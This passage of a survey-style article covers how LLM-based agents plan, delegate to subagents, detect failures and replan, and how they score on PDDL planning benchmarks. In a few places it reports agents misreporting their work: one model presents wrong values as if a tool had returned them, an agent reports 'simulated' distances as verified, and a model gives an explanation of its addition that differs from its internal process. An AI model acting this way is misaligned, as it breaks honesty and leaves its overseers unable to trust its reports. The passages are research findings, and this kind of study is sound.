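In the basic loop, the model decides when the work is finished, because the loop ends as soon as the model writes a message without a tool call. Many designers also limit the number of turns. Google's Gemini CLI allows 100 turns by default and Hermes, an open-source agent, allows 90, while OpenCode and a minimal agent called Pi set no limit.

Scaffolds may also intervene when an agent is stuck. Yao and colleagues noticed that their ReAct agents sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions. Gemini CLI now stops an agent after five identical tool calls. After three, OpenCode prompts the user to decide what to do.

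Prompts usually cover when the agent should ask for help. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* suggests telling an agent to stop for clarification only if the scope of the task changes significantly, something blocks it, the user needs to make a decision, or the next action would be destructive or irreversible. The designer writes this rule, but the model judges whether it applies, such as whether a doubled ferry price calls for a decision from the user.

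Claude Code's /goal command means the agent no longer decides when to stop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains that the user states a condition, such as a minimum score on a website speed test. Whenever the agent tries to finish, a separate model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it is not met, up to any limit on turns that the user has set. The agent may work for much longer without supervision, but it has less planning autonomy because it makes one fewer decision.

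### Workflows, agents and designs in between

Schluntz and Zhang divide systems built on language models into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the steps and their order, and language models carry out some of the steps. In an agent, the model directs the process.

A courier workflow might use one model call to extract the address and deadline from an email, a conventional program to find the route, and another model call to write the confirmation. It would handle an oddly worded email better than a script could. But if the motorway closed after the van had left, the workflow would not respond unless the designer had included a step for that. In this respect it resembles a behaviour tree with a language model at some of its leaves.

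Anthropic's essay describes five common workflow patterns, which leave different amounts to the model:

- In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the one before it. The designer fixes all the steps.
- In routing, a model sorts requests into types and sends each type down a path that the designer prepared.
- In parallelisation, several model calls work at the same time, either on separate parts of a task or on the same task so that the program can compare their answers.
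- In an evaluator-optimiser workflow, one model call criticises another's output until it is good enough, so a model helps to decide when to stop.
- In an orchestrator-workers workflow, a central model divides the task into subtasks and hands them to other model calls.

The orchestrator-workers pattern fits poorly in the workflow category. Schluntz and Zhang put it there because the designer fixed the overall arrangement, but the central model chooses the subgoals. An HTN planner can choose subgoals only within the methods its designer wrote.

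Other designs lie in between. Aider, one of the older coding agents, applies the model's edits, checks the code for errors, and calls the model again if it finds any, up to three times by default. The designer set that cycle, but the model chooses every edit. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, a change to the instructions for Codex's planning mode, sets out three phases of work but relies on the model to follow them. An agent can also use scripts. Anthropic advises developers to give Claude Code a ready-made script for predictable jobs such as filling in a form, so that the model doesn't have to work out the steps each time.

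Schluntz and Zhang recommend workflows for well-defined tasks, where predictability matters, and agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps are needed. They also warn that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

### What training supplies

Prompts and tools explain only part of what an agent does. None of the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues studied instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, which suggests that the designers rely on the model's training for that. Hermes sends GPT, Gemini and several other model families reminders about using tools, but never sends them to Claude. Comments in its code cite the failures of particular models as the reason. The models evidently differ in their default behavior, and the designers adjust their instructions accordingly.

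A language model first learns from text that includes many accounts of how people plan. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If courier agents deliver more parcels when they check the roads first, training can make checking the roads a habit, even though no one wrote a rule requiring it.

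Yao and colleagues ran an early experiment with a simpler kind of training. Their smaller models did badly when they were only prompted with example runs. The researchers then trained these models on 3,000 runs that had led to correct answers to factual questions. After this training, the smallest model beat every prompting method they had tried on a model nearly eight times its size. They proposed reinforcement learning as a way to improve the models further.

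Model developers choose some of an LLM's planning habits. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* states that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to begin with a clear plan and give regular progress updates. For GPT-5-Codex, a later coding model, OpenAI (2025) recommends short prompts because training has already built in many practices that prompt writers once had to ask for, and too many instructions can worsen the results.

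Designers still use prompts to supply what training leaves out. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives Codex a template for long planning documents and a name for them that never appeared in its training. With a very similar template, Codex worked for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

Barbaste and colleagues think training is gradually replacing instructions. For example, the prompt for GPT-5.2 in Codex included a rule against fixing unrelated bugs, but the prompts for the newest models omit it. The researchers suggest that these models learned the rule in training. This evidence is indirect, because designers also drop rules they no longer want. Mistral Vibe's prompt, for instance, used to include a ban on committing code (saving a change to the project's permanent record) and now includes instructions for doing it.

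### Whose decisions are trained habits?

Suppose a system prompt tells the courier agent to check every road before it dispatches a van. That rule is clearly the designer's decision. Later, the designer trains the model to check roads without being told to and deletes the rule from the prompt. There is a good case for still counting the habit as the designer's decision, because the agent behaves as before and it would be strange to say that moving the rule from the prompt into the model gave it autonomy. GPT-5's opening plans are a habit of this kind, since OpenAI decided that the model should write them.

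The argument can also cover habits the developer never intended, because the developer still chose the training tasks and the scoring. If the scoring rewards finished work but never rewards asking the user a question, the model may learn to guess in cases where it should ask.

But not every choice shaped by training should count as the designer's. Training shaped all of AlphaZero's play, though nobody at DeepMind chose its moves. If every trained choice were the designer's, AlphaZero would decide nothing, and neither would any LLM-based agent, because everything a language model writes depends on its training. Every system that learns would have zero planning autonomy, so the measure would be useless for comparing them.

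A habit also leaves many decisions to the agent. The developer could decide in advance that the agent should check the roads for every parcel, but not that this van should go through Lille, because that depended on a closure that hadn't happened yet. It is therefore reasonable to treat a habit the developer trained on purpose like a line in the system prompt, which narrows a decision, and to credit the agent with what it chooses within those limits.

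Accidental habits are harder to assign. No designer or user chose them, so they count towards the agent's share, even though they can be as rigid as a script. Outside observers often cannot tell which habits were accidental, because a model that asks too few questions behaves the same way whether or not its developer intended this.

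## How LLM-based agents break a goal into steps and revise the plan

In the basic agent loop, a model can keep calling tools until it finishes, without ever writing down a plan. Many agents still write text that divides up the work, such as a full list of steps at the start, short notes between actions, or instructions for subagents. Planning often goes wrong when something else has to read that text and act on it.

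### Writing the whole plan first

Plan-and-Solve, a prompting method from 2023, prompts a language model to devise a plan and then carry it out, all in one answer. Agents with tools usually split this work between a planner and an executor. The planner, a call to a model, turns the request into a list of steps. The executor, often the same model with a different prompt, carries them out.

If a courier agent plans its route before anyone has checked the roads, it may send the van down a closed motorway. Every form of offline planning has this weakness. A search program at least checks each step against its model of the world, whereas a language model can propose taking a ferry that doesn't exist.

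An agent may also write a plan and then not follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write a plan and then act in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in the context. A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. On household tasks in a text-based game, web tasks and programming tasks, only 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and the type of task. On a second set of web tasks, 42% to 68% passed. The models followed longer plans less often. On the first set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 10% of those with eight to ten.

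These figures are rough. The checker fails a run that skips a step, even if the agent had a good reason to skip it. On a sample of 100 runs, its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of two human annotators, who agreed with each other barely more.

Sometimes an agent has a good plan but can't carry it out. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave human-written subgoals for tasks on live websites to an agent running on GPT-5-nano, a small model. The agent completed all the subgoals in only 38.5% of cases, and about a third of its actions changed nothing on the page.

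### Planning between actions

A ReAct agent plans by writing thoughts between actions, and the model processes these thoughts again with each new result. The courier agent can therefore respond to the closed motorway as soon as a result mentions it. But the context may never contain the whole route, and each step can look sensible while the van gets no closer to London.

The two approaches can be combined. In one of Oota and colleagues' scaffolds, the model writes a full list of steps, carries out one, and then revises the rest if necessary. With DeepSeek-V4 on the household tasks, this agent succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 56% for an agent that had to follow a fixed list and 48% for one that only had the plan in its context. On one set of web tasks, however, Gemma-4 did best with the fixed list.

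The quality of the written plan mattered little in these tests. A language model graded the plans for the household tasks, and its grades barely correlated with success.

### Handing parts to subagents

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes splitting work among several agents as the main way the field has moved beyond a single agent loop. A lead agent usually delegates through an ordinary tool call. According to *AOrchestra* (2026), such an agent can typically act in the environment itself, hand a subtask to a subagent, or finish. In some designs, the lead agent can't act in the environment and can only delegate or finish.

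The lead agent writes an assignment, and the subagent reads it in a fresh context. *MS-Eval* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, Codex and other products, each subagent has its own specialised prompt and a restricted set of tools, and returns its results to the lead agent. This keeps pages of search results out of the lead agent's context, but the subagent depends on what the assignment includes. If the lead agent asks for "the cheapest ferry to Dover" and leaves out the deadline, the subagent may correctly report a Sunday sailing for a parcel due on Friday.

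The lead agent sets each subagent's goal, just as a user sets the lead agent's goal. The system as a whole may have a lot of planning autonomy even if each subagent has little.

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegation makes answers more accurate. The researchers asked four models for sets of facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one setup, a single agent searched the web. In another, a lead agent without web access had to send each question to a subagent that could search. For facts from before the models' training data ended, both setups answered 77% of the items correctly on average. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating system 66%. In the worst case, GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth rates fell from 89% with a single agent to 35% with delegation.

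The records of these runs show that information was lost in both directions between lead agents and subagents. One lead agent had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a new book it didn't know. It assumed the title was a film and told the subagent to look for one. In another run, a website blocked the subagent, which didn't report this, so the lead agent kept sending requests that ran into the same block. A third lead agent received the correct year for a novel but rejected it in favour of its own false memory. Telling subagents to report failed searches helped only a little.

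The test put delegation at a disadvantage because each request involved only a handful of facts, so the single agent never had to handle the very long contexts that subagents are meant to prevent. But the errors could also occur in larger tasks. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct other agents, lists similar faults for graders to look for, including vague assignments such as "help me think", subagents with overlapping jobs, and lead agents that wait for a result and then ignore it.

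### Explicit and implicit planning

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, distinguish explicit planning, in which the model writes a plan before acting, from implicit planning, the habits that shape a run turn by turn. These habits include how finely the agent divides the work, how long it explores before changing anything, the order in which it uses its tools, and what it does after a failure. For example, a courier agent that always checks the roads before booking a van is planning implicitly, even if it never writes a plan.

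Developers often train open models on recorded runs from a single scaffold, and these models tend to do worse in other scaffolds. One model solved 49.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, when it ran in OpenHands, the scaffold used for its training. It solved 20.4% in the much simpler mini-swe-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues, whose study began with this problem, suspected that the models had learned one scaffold's way of planning.

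Researchers wrote software that translates messages between a scaffold and a model, so that any model can run in an unmodified scaffold. In the first experiment, they kept the scaffold (Claude Code) and the acting model (Qwen3-Coder-30B) the same and changed only who wrote the plan. The model solved 42.8% of the issues without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, and 57.8% with a plan written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

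The researchers attribute the 15-point gain entirely to the quality of the plan. But the planner could read the code for up to 500 turns before writing anything, so some of the gain may have come from findings included in the plan, perhaps even the location of the bug.

In the second experiment, Thangarajah and colleagues trained the acting model on 576 successful runs by another model in Claude Code. The version trained only on the planning phase of each run solved 53.8% of the issues without writing a plan, 11 points more than before training, and did no better when it wrote a plan first. The version trained on both planning and execution solved 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one. They conclude that both versions had acquired the implicit habits, but only the second had learned how to use a written plan.

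Finally, they moved the second version to scaffolds it had never seen.

| Scaffold | Before training, no plan | Before training, own plan | After training, no plan | After training, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, version used in training | 42.8% | 48.2% | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude Code, newer version | not tested | not tested | 54.6% | 57.2% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
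| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

Some of what the model learned transferred, but most of the gain was limited to Claude Code. In OpenCode without a plan, the improvement was eight issues out of 500.

It is less certain that the transferred skill was planning. The planning phases averaged about 25 turns, so the model may have learned how to explore code with Claude Code's tools. The researchers didn't train a version on execution alone for comparison, and they acknowledge that general practice on successful runs may explain part of the gain. They also acknowledge that scaffolds differ in tool formats and context handling as well as in planning. One model's score fell to 8.4% in OpenCode mainly because the scaffold couldn't read its tool calls.

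Their argument that training causes the trouble also has a weakness. They point out that untrained models' scores vary by fewer percentage points from one scaffold to another, but those scores are also lower, so they have less room to fall. The untrained Qwen3-32B fell from 29% in OpenHands to 8% in mini-swe-agent, a larger proportional drop than for any of the three models trained from it between the same two scaffolds.

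### Noticing that a step has failed

An agent can revise its plan only if something shows that the plan has gone wrong. The easiest case is an error message, such as "no van available" from the dispatch tool, which the model reads at the next step. Some scaffolds add their own check. In the system that Aghzal and colleagues tested, a language model compares the web page with the intended result after each subgoal and decides whether to continue, try again or replan. Without such a check or an error message, the model has to detect the problem by comparing what it reads with the expected result. For example, every tool will report success even if the model books the van for the wrong Friday.

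Such mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models, most of them from 2025. Human annotators judged that half of the runs had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7, had passed the point after which the agent never got back on course by about step 12, and had shown the first visible sign of trouble by about step 16. By the time an error message appears, it may be too late to save the run. However, the annotators worked in hindsight, and a better agent might have recovered after step 12.

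Agents also fail to act on evidence already in their context. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine 95 failed runs of older multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs, and in 19 an agent mentioned it but carried on regardless. One agent whose job was to check the results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

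### Replanning and trying again

Two methods from 2023 popularised self-correction through prompting. In Self-Refine, a model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it. In Reflexion, an agent that fails at a task writes a note on what went wrong, and the scaffold puts the note into the context for the next attempt. Both methods leave the model itself unchanged and depend on its limited ability to find its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a checker adds little if it has only the same information as the agent it checks.

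Newer agents often replan in the middle of a task. After a failed subgoal, Aghzal and colleagues' system prompts the model to judge whether the plan can be saved. If it can, the model continues from the last subgoal it completed. Otherwise, it writes a new plan. The courier agent, for example, would take the road through Lille in the first case and switch to a train in the second. One round of replanning substantially improved the success rate. The new plans resembled the human-written ones less than the original plans did, but the agent completed more of their subgoals. Exploring the website had presumably given the model more information about what it could do there.

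Other studies found that agents changed their actions without correcting the underlying mistake. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, usually by replanning or retrying, but none of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief or other error. Typically, the agent chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and soon got stuck again. The researchers selected only failed runs, which excluded any that replanning had rescued, so this result doesn't mean that replanning rarely works.

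Models also differ in what they do when a route is blocked. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested this with tasks that always had another route to the goal, and told the models that every task was solvable. In 80.6% of its counted failures, GPT-5.4 explicitly gave up. DeepSeek-V4-Flash more often gave a wrong value as if a tool had returned it, while Gemini-3.5-Flash tended to keep searching without making progress.

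*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that revising a decision in the context doesn't undo its effects on the environment. If the agent has deleted a file or paid for a ferry, the new plan has to start from there. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, address this by saving the context and the environment together at intervals. The agent can then return to an earlier point while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt, which raised success rates with several models and scaffolds. The method only works if the scaffold can restore the environment, so it can recover a folder of files but can't reverse a payment to a ferry company.

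### Clinging to a plan and losing track of it

An agent can stick to a bad plan for too long. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

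*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether wasted effort makes agents even less likely to change strategy. The experimenters gave some search agents a made-up history of unsuccessful searches and others an equally long history of neutral documents. The unsuccessful searches made some agents less likely to change strategy, which suggests that the length of the context was not the only cause. People are similarly reluctant to abandon a project they have invested in, but the explanation may be simpler for a language model. It has learned to continue text, and the most natural continuation of a long record of one strategy is more of that strategy.

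Agents can also have the opposite fault and lose track of a good plan. *OdysseyArena* (2026) found both faults among 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 38 runs the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, and in 27 it gathered useful evidence but failed to use it later. Some runs had both faults.

Based on 21,120 runs of a coding agent, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) report in *From Plan to Action* that periodically reminding the agent of its plan can reduce departures from it and improve results. They also found that a poor plan is worse than no plan. Reminders of a poor plan may therefore do harm, and a scaffold that issues reminders automatically cannot distinguish a poor plan from a good one.

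Search-based agents avoid both faults. A new search starts from the current state, so the time spent on the old route isn't part of the calculation. The goal also can't be lost during a long run, because it stays in the problem description throughout.

### Does the model look ahead before it writes?

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could in principle write a plan without preparing for any word beyond the next one. Researchers have examined the internal workings of models to find out whether they do prepare for later words. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a strict standard for this: the model must represent a later word internally, and that representation must cause both the word itself and the text that leads up to it. For example, if the later word is "accountant", its representation must also cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it.

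Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because the model knows in advance what the last word of a line must rhyme with. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers could identify patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular concepts, and they found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

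The researchers then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote towards "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they inserted a pattern for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It also changed the middle of the line to fit. After a first line about clouds and rain, for example, inserting "green" produced a line about the world being wet and green. This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme first and writes towards it. But the researchers found words chosen in advance in only about half of the poems they investigated, and they could not tell whether the model had improvised the rest or their method had missed the planned words.

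Results for other models are mixed. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the same poem by improvising. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models by replacing the internal activity at the line break of one poem with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although information about the rhyme was present at the line break. Both relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

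The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it chooses the words in between to lead up to that word. By its measures, 23 open models show signs of planning, including some with only a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the larger Qwen-3 models it tested chose a rhyme in advance (forward planning) but showed little sign of writing towards it (backward planning).

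Neural networks can learn to look ahead when their task requires it. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of this inside a network trained to play chess. Because a chess move is only as good as the positions it leads to, and the rules never change, a network that must choose a good move without writing anything down benefits from anticipating the replies.

None of this shows that an LLM-based agent has planned a whole route by the time it makes its first tool call. In the poems from Ma and Rui's experiments, the rhyme was about eight tokens away, and everything the model needed was already in its context. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui could not predict the token eight places ahead from the model's activity any better than from word frequencies. Handling a delivery takes thousands of tokens and depends on road reports and timetables that the model hasn't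 read yet. The experiments don't rule out longer plans inside a model, since a model might represent "go through Lille" without representing its exact words. But an agent depends less on a hidden plan than a chess network does, because it can write its plan down and read it again.

### Can a written plan be trusted?

An agent's written plan may not be an accurate record of how it chose its actions. The Anthropic researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain how it had done so. Its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the researchers had traced a different process inside the model, in which one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. The model had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

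However, a plan differs from an after-the-fact explanation because the agent reads the plan before acting. In Thangarajah and colleagues' first experiment, changing the plan could change the outcome, so the text has some influence. More recent work by Anthropic also suggests that language is closer to the model's reasoning than the addition example implies. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new papers, summarises a finding that a small set of concepts the model can put into words carries its reasoning over several steps, apart from more automatic processing. But the same technique uncovered reasoning by the model that did not appear in its text.

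The courier agent may write in its plan that it chose the road through Lille because the motorway was shut. The log of its tool calls can show that it read the traffic report and booked that route, but not that the report was the reason. It might have chosen Lille anyway. To find out, someone would have to run the agent again with the motorway open and see whether it still chooses Lille.

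## Whether language models can find valid plans on their own

The strictest way to test whether a language model can plan is to state a problem in PDDL and have a program check every action the model proposes, because a plan can read well and still fail at the first step. Until about 2024, models did badly on such tests. The best ones now solve roughly as many problems as conventional planners, at least when they receive a complete description of the problem and only have to write the plan without carrying it out. Researchers know less about how well these models plan while acting, and whether they notice when no plan exists.

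### The argument that language models can't plan

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests for language models. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Corrêa and colleagues note that these problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Even so, the models of the time often wrote plausible plans that broke the rules.

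The researchers also tested a disguised version of the puzzle, "Mystery Blocksworld", which keeps the same rules but gives every action and relation a new name unrelated to blocks. The disguise does not affect a search program, which uses only preconditions and effects, but language models did even worse than on the original puzzle.

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper that language models can't plan on their own. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the critics' argument that a model given a new problem produces something similar to the many plans in its training data, which they call approximate retrieval. To compute a plan, the model would have to work out the state that each action leads to, and the critics thought it lacked the internal model of the world needed to do so. *One STEP at a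 time* (2024) also reports the criticism that models which write one token after another can't verify their own plans. Kambhampati's group still thought language models could be useful as a source of suggestions for a program that checks plans.

If language models only retrieve plans, they should do very badly when the familiar words in a problem are replaced, and they should fail on problems much larger than those in their training data. Asking a model to check its own plan shouldn't help either, because checking requires the same missing ability.

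Early evidence mostly supported this view. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) describes a follow-up study in which models' criticism of their own plans made the plans worse, while a reliable external checker improved them. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ran a gradual version of the disguise test on Qwen 2.5-72B, a model without reasoning training, replacing more and more of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40% when all the names were replaced. Familiar words helped, but a model that relied on them entirely should have done worse than 40%.

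Reasoning models soon did better. Goebel and Zips tested nine models on 93 problems from past planning competitions in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025). OpenAI's o1 and the "thinking" version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each solved 63.4%. But the competitions took place between 2000 and 2014, so the models may have seen solutions in training. Goebel and Zips couldn't tell how much of the success was recall.

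### A test with 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues reduced that risk by generating new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some were large, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools. A problem counted as solved only if the validator VAL accepted the plan.

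The table shows how many problems the two strongest GPT and Gemini models solved, compared with Scorpion Maidu, which won the 2023 competition's track for finding any valid plan. In the disguised versions, random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
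| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile: paint a floor pattern | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes into place | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages by road | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
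| **Total (360)** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **152** | **231** |

LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline, solved 204 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so nearly all of the progress in OpenAI's models came with GPT-5.

Gemini's lead of 11 problems over Scorpion Maidu is weak evidence that it performs better, because Gemini had only one attempt at each problem and its results vary by chance. In Transport, for example, it solved four more problems when the names were disguised, even though disguising them removes information. A safer conclusion is that the best model and the best planner performed about equally well.

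The models did best in Spanner and Childsnack, where a plan repeats the same few actions many times. The search-based planner Scorpion Maidu led clearly in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. In Sokoban, boxes can be pushed but never pulled, so one wrong push can make a problem unsolvable, but a search program can abandon that branch. Miconic has simple rules, but a lift with hundreds of passengers needs a very long plan, which gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Even so, GPT-5 wrote one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

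### Retrieval or computation?

The disguised problems test the retrieval argument most directly. GPT-4.1 solved none of them. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, scored 41% lower on them than on the undisguised versions, and GPT-5 scored 26% lower, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 6% lower.

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on the disguised problems and found that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from the structure of the rules. It might then have used what it remembered about these puzzles. But disguising the problems lowered its score by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never did. Recognition therefore can't explain why Gemini did so well on the disguised problems.

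A model seems unlikely to retrieve a valid plan for a newly generated problem whose names are random strings. A weaker version of the argument, that the model retrieves a method and applies it, is still plausible. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, a well-known approach that works for any arrangement. But to do this with dozens of blocks, the model has to keep track of where each one is, which the critics thought language models couldn't do.

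### Cost and shortest plans

The planners needed far less computing power than the language models. They ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds, if they solved it at all. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. The comparison doesn't show what a planner could do with as much hardware as the models had.

The benchmark used by Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

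Bohnet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measured how close Gemini 3 Pro came. They built Blocksworld problems in which the model had to dig out certain target blocks and stack them in a new tower. If each old tower contains at most one target and the bottom target already stands on the table, the shortest plan has

2 × (number of blocks on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

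actions. Each covering block takes two actions, to lift it off and put it on the table, and each target after the first takes two more, to pick it up and stack it. With two targets, one under three blocks and the other under one, the shortest plan has 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 10 actions.

When the researchers increased the number of targets, Gemini found a valid plan for about 58% of the problems and a shortest plan for 21%. With two targets in each tower, it again found a valid plan for about 58%, but a shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. These figures are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which describes the models as tracking the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". A* solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. The formula also shows that the problems are simple for anyone who knows the trick, so they favour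 a solver that can spot the trick over a general search.

### Older models did worse when they acted

An agent usually chooses one action at a time and reads the result before choosing the next, whereas the models in Corrêa and colleagues' test wrote the whole plan in advance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared these two approaches, called online and offline planning. They wrote 50 problems in plain English, each with a hidden PDDL model, in five domains that included hospital beds and computer servers. Forty were solvable, with shortest plans of 2 to 63 actions, and ten were not.

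Offline, a model had to return a complete plan or declare the problem unsolvable. Online, it could call tools that described the situation or take an action, and an impossible action ended the run as a failure. The table gives the percentage of solvable problems that each model solved.

| Method | Tokens per problem | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
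| **Offline** | | | | | |
| Direct answer | 1,500 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain of thought | 4,300 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2,900 | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back | 3,000 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine | 7,100 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32,300 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| **Online** | | | | | |
| ReAct | 25,600 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
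| Reflexion | 28,700 | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| ReAct with a critic | 45,100 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

All four models are old, and none is a reasoning model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because the prompting methods predate reasoning models and do part of what those models now do by themselves. The scores therefore don't show how current systems perform.

Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason in writing before it answers, and Step-Back has it list the constraints first. Tree of Thoughts compares several beginnings of a plan and develops the most promising. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer and did worse with three of the four models. Among the online methods, neither Reflexion, which adds notes on past errors, nor the critic, which adds a second model call to approve each action, ever beat plain ReAct. With only 40 solvable problems,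 no difference between methods was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Every model did worse online than offline. This is surprising, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent in their environment never has to do worse by acting. Take any offline planner. An online agent can copy it as follows:

1. It makes four information calls, which together return everything in the offline description.
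2. It runs the offline planner on that description, without taking any action yet.
3. If the planner declares the problem unsolvable, the agent does the same. Otherwise, it carries out the plan one action at a time and then reports that it has finished.

Since the environment starts in the same state and actions are deterministic, a plan that is valid offline also works online if the agent has enough calls. A plan of n actions takes n + 5 calls. For a solvable problem whose shortest plan has L actions, the limit was 20 or 3L calls, whichever was larger. For example, a ten-action plan takes 15 calls, and the agent has 30 if no shorter plan exists. Every successful offline plan in the study fitted within the limit.

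The agents were responsible for scoring lower than the offline planners. They queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. About two-thirds of the runs on solvable problems ended with an impossible action. But a lack of checking can't fully explain the lower scores, because the offline planners couldn't check anything and still did better. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to actions before they had a complete plan.

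The rule that one impossible action ends the run also made the agents' results much worse. In most scaffolds, the agent would receive an error message and could try something else. The rule is reasonable for a hospital, where moving a patient into an occupied bed does harm, but most agents work under less strict conditions.

### What changed with reasoning models

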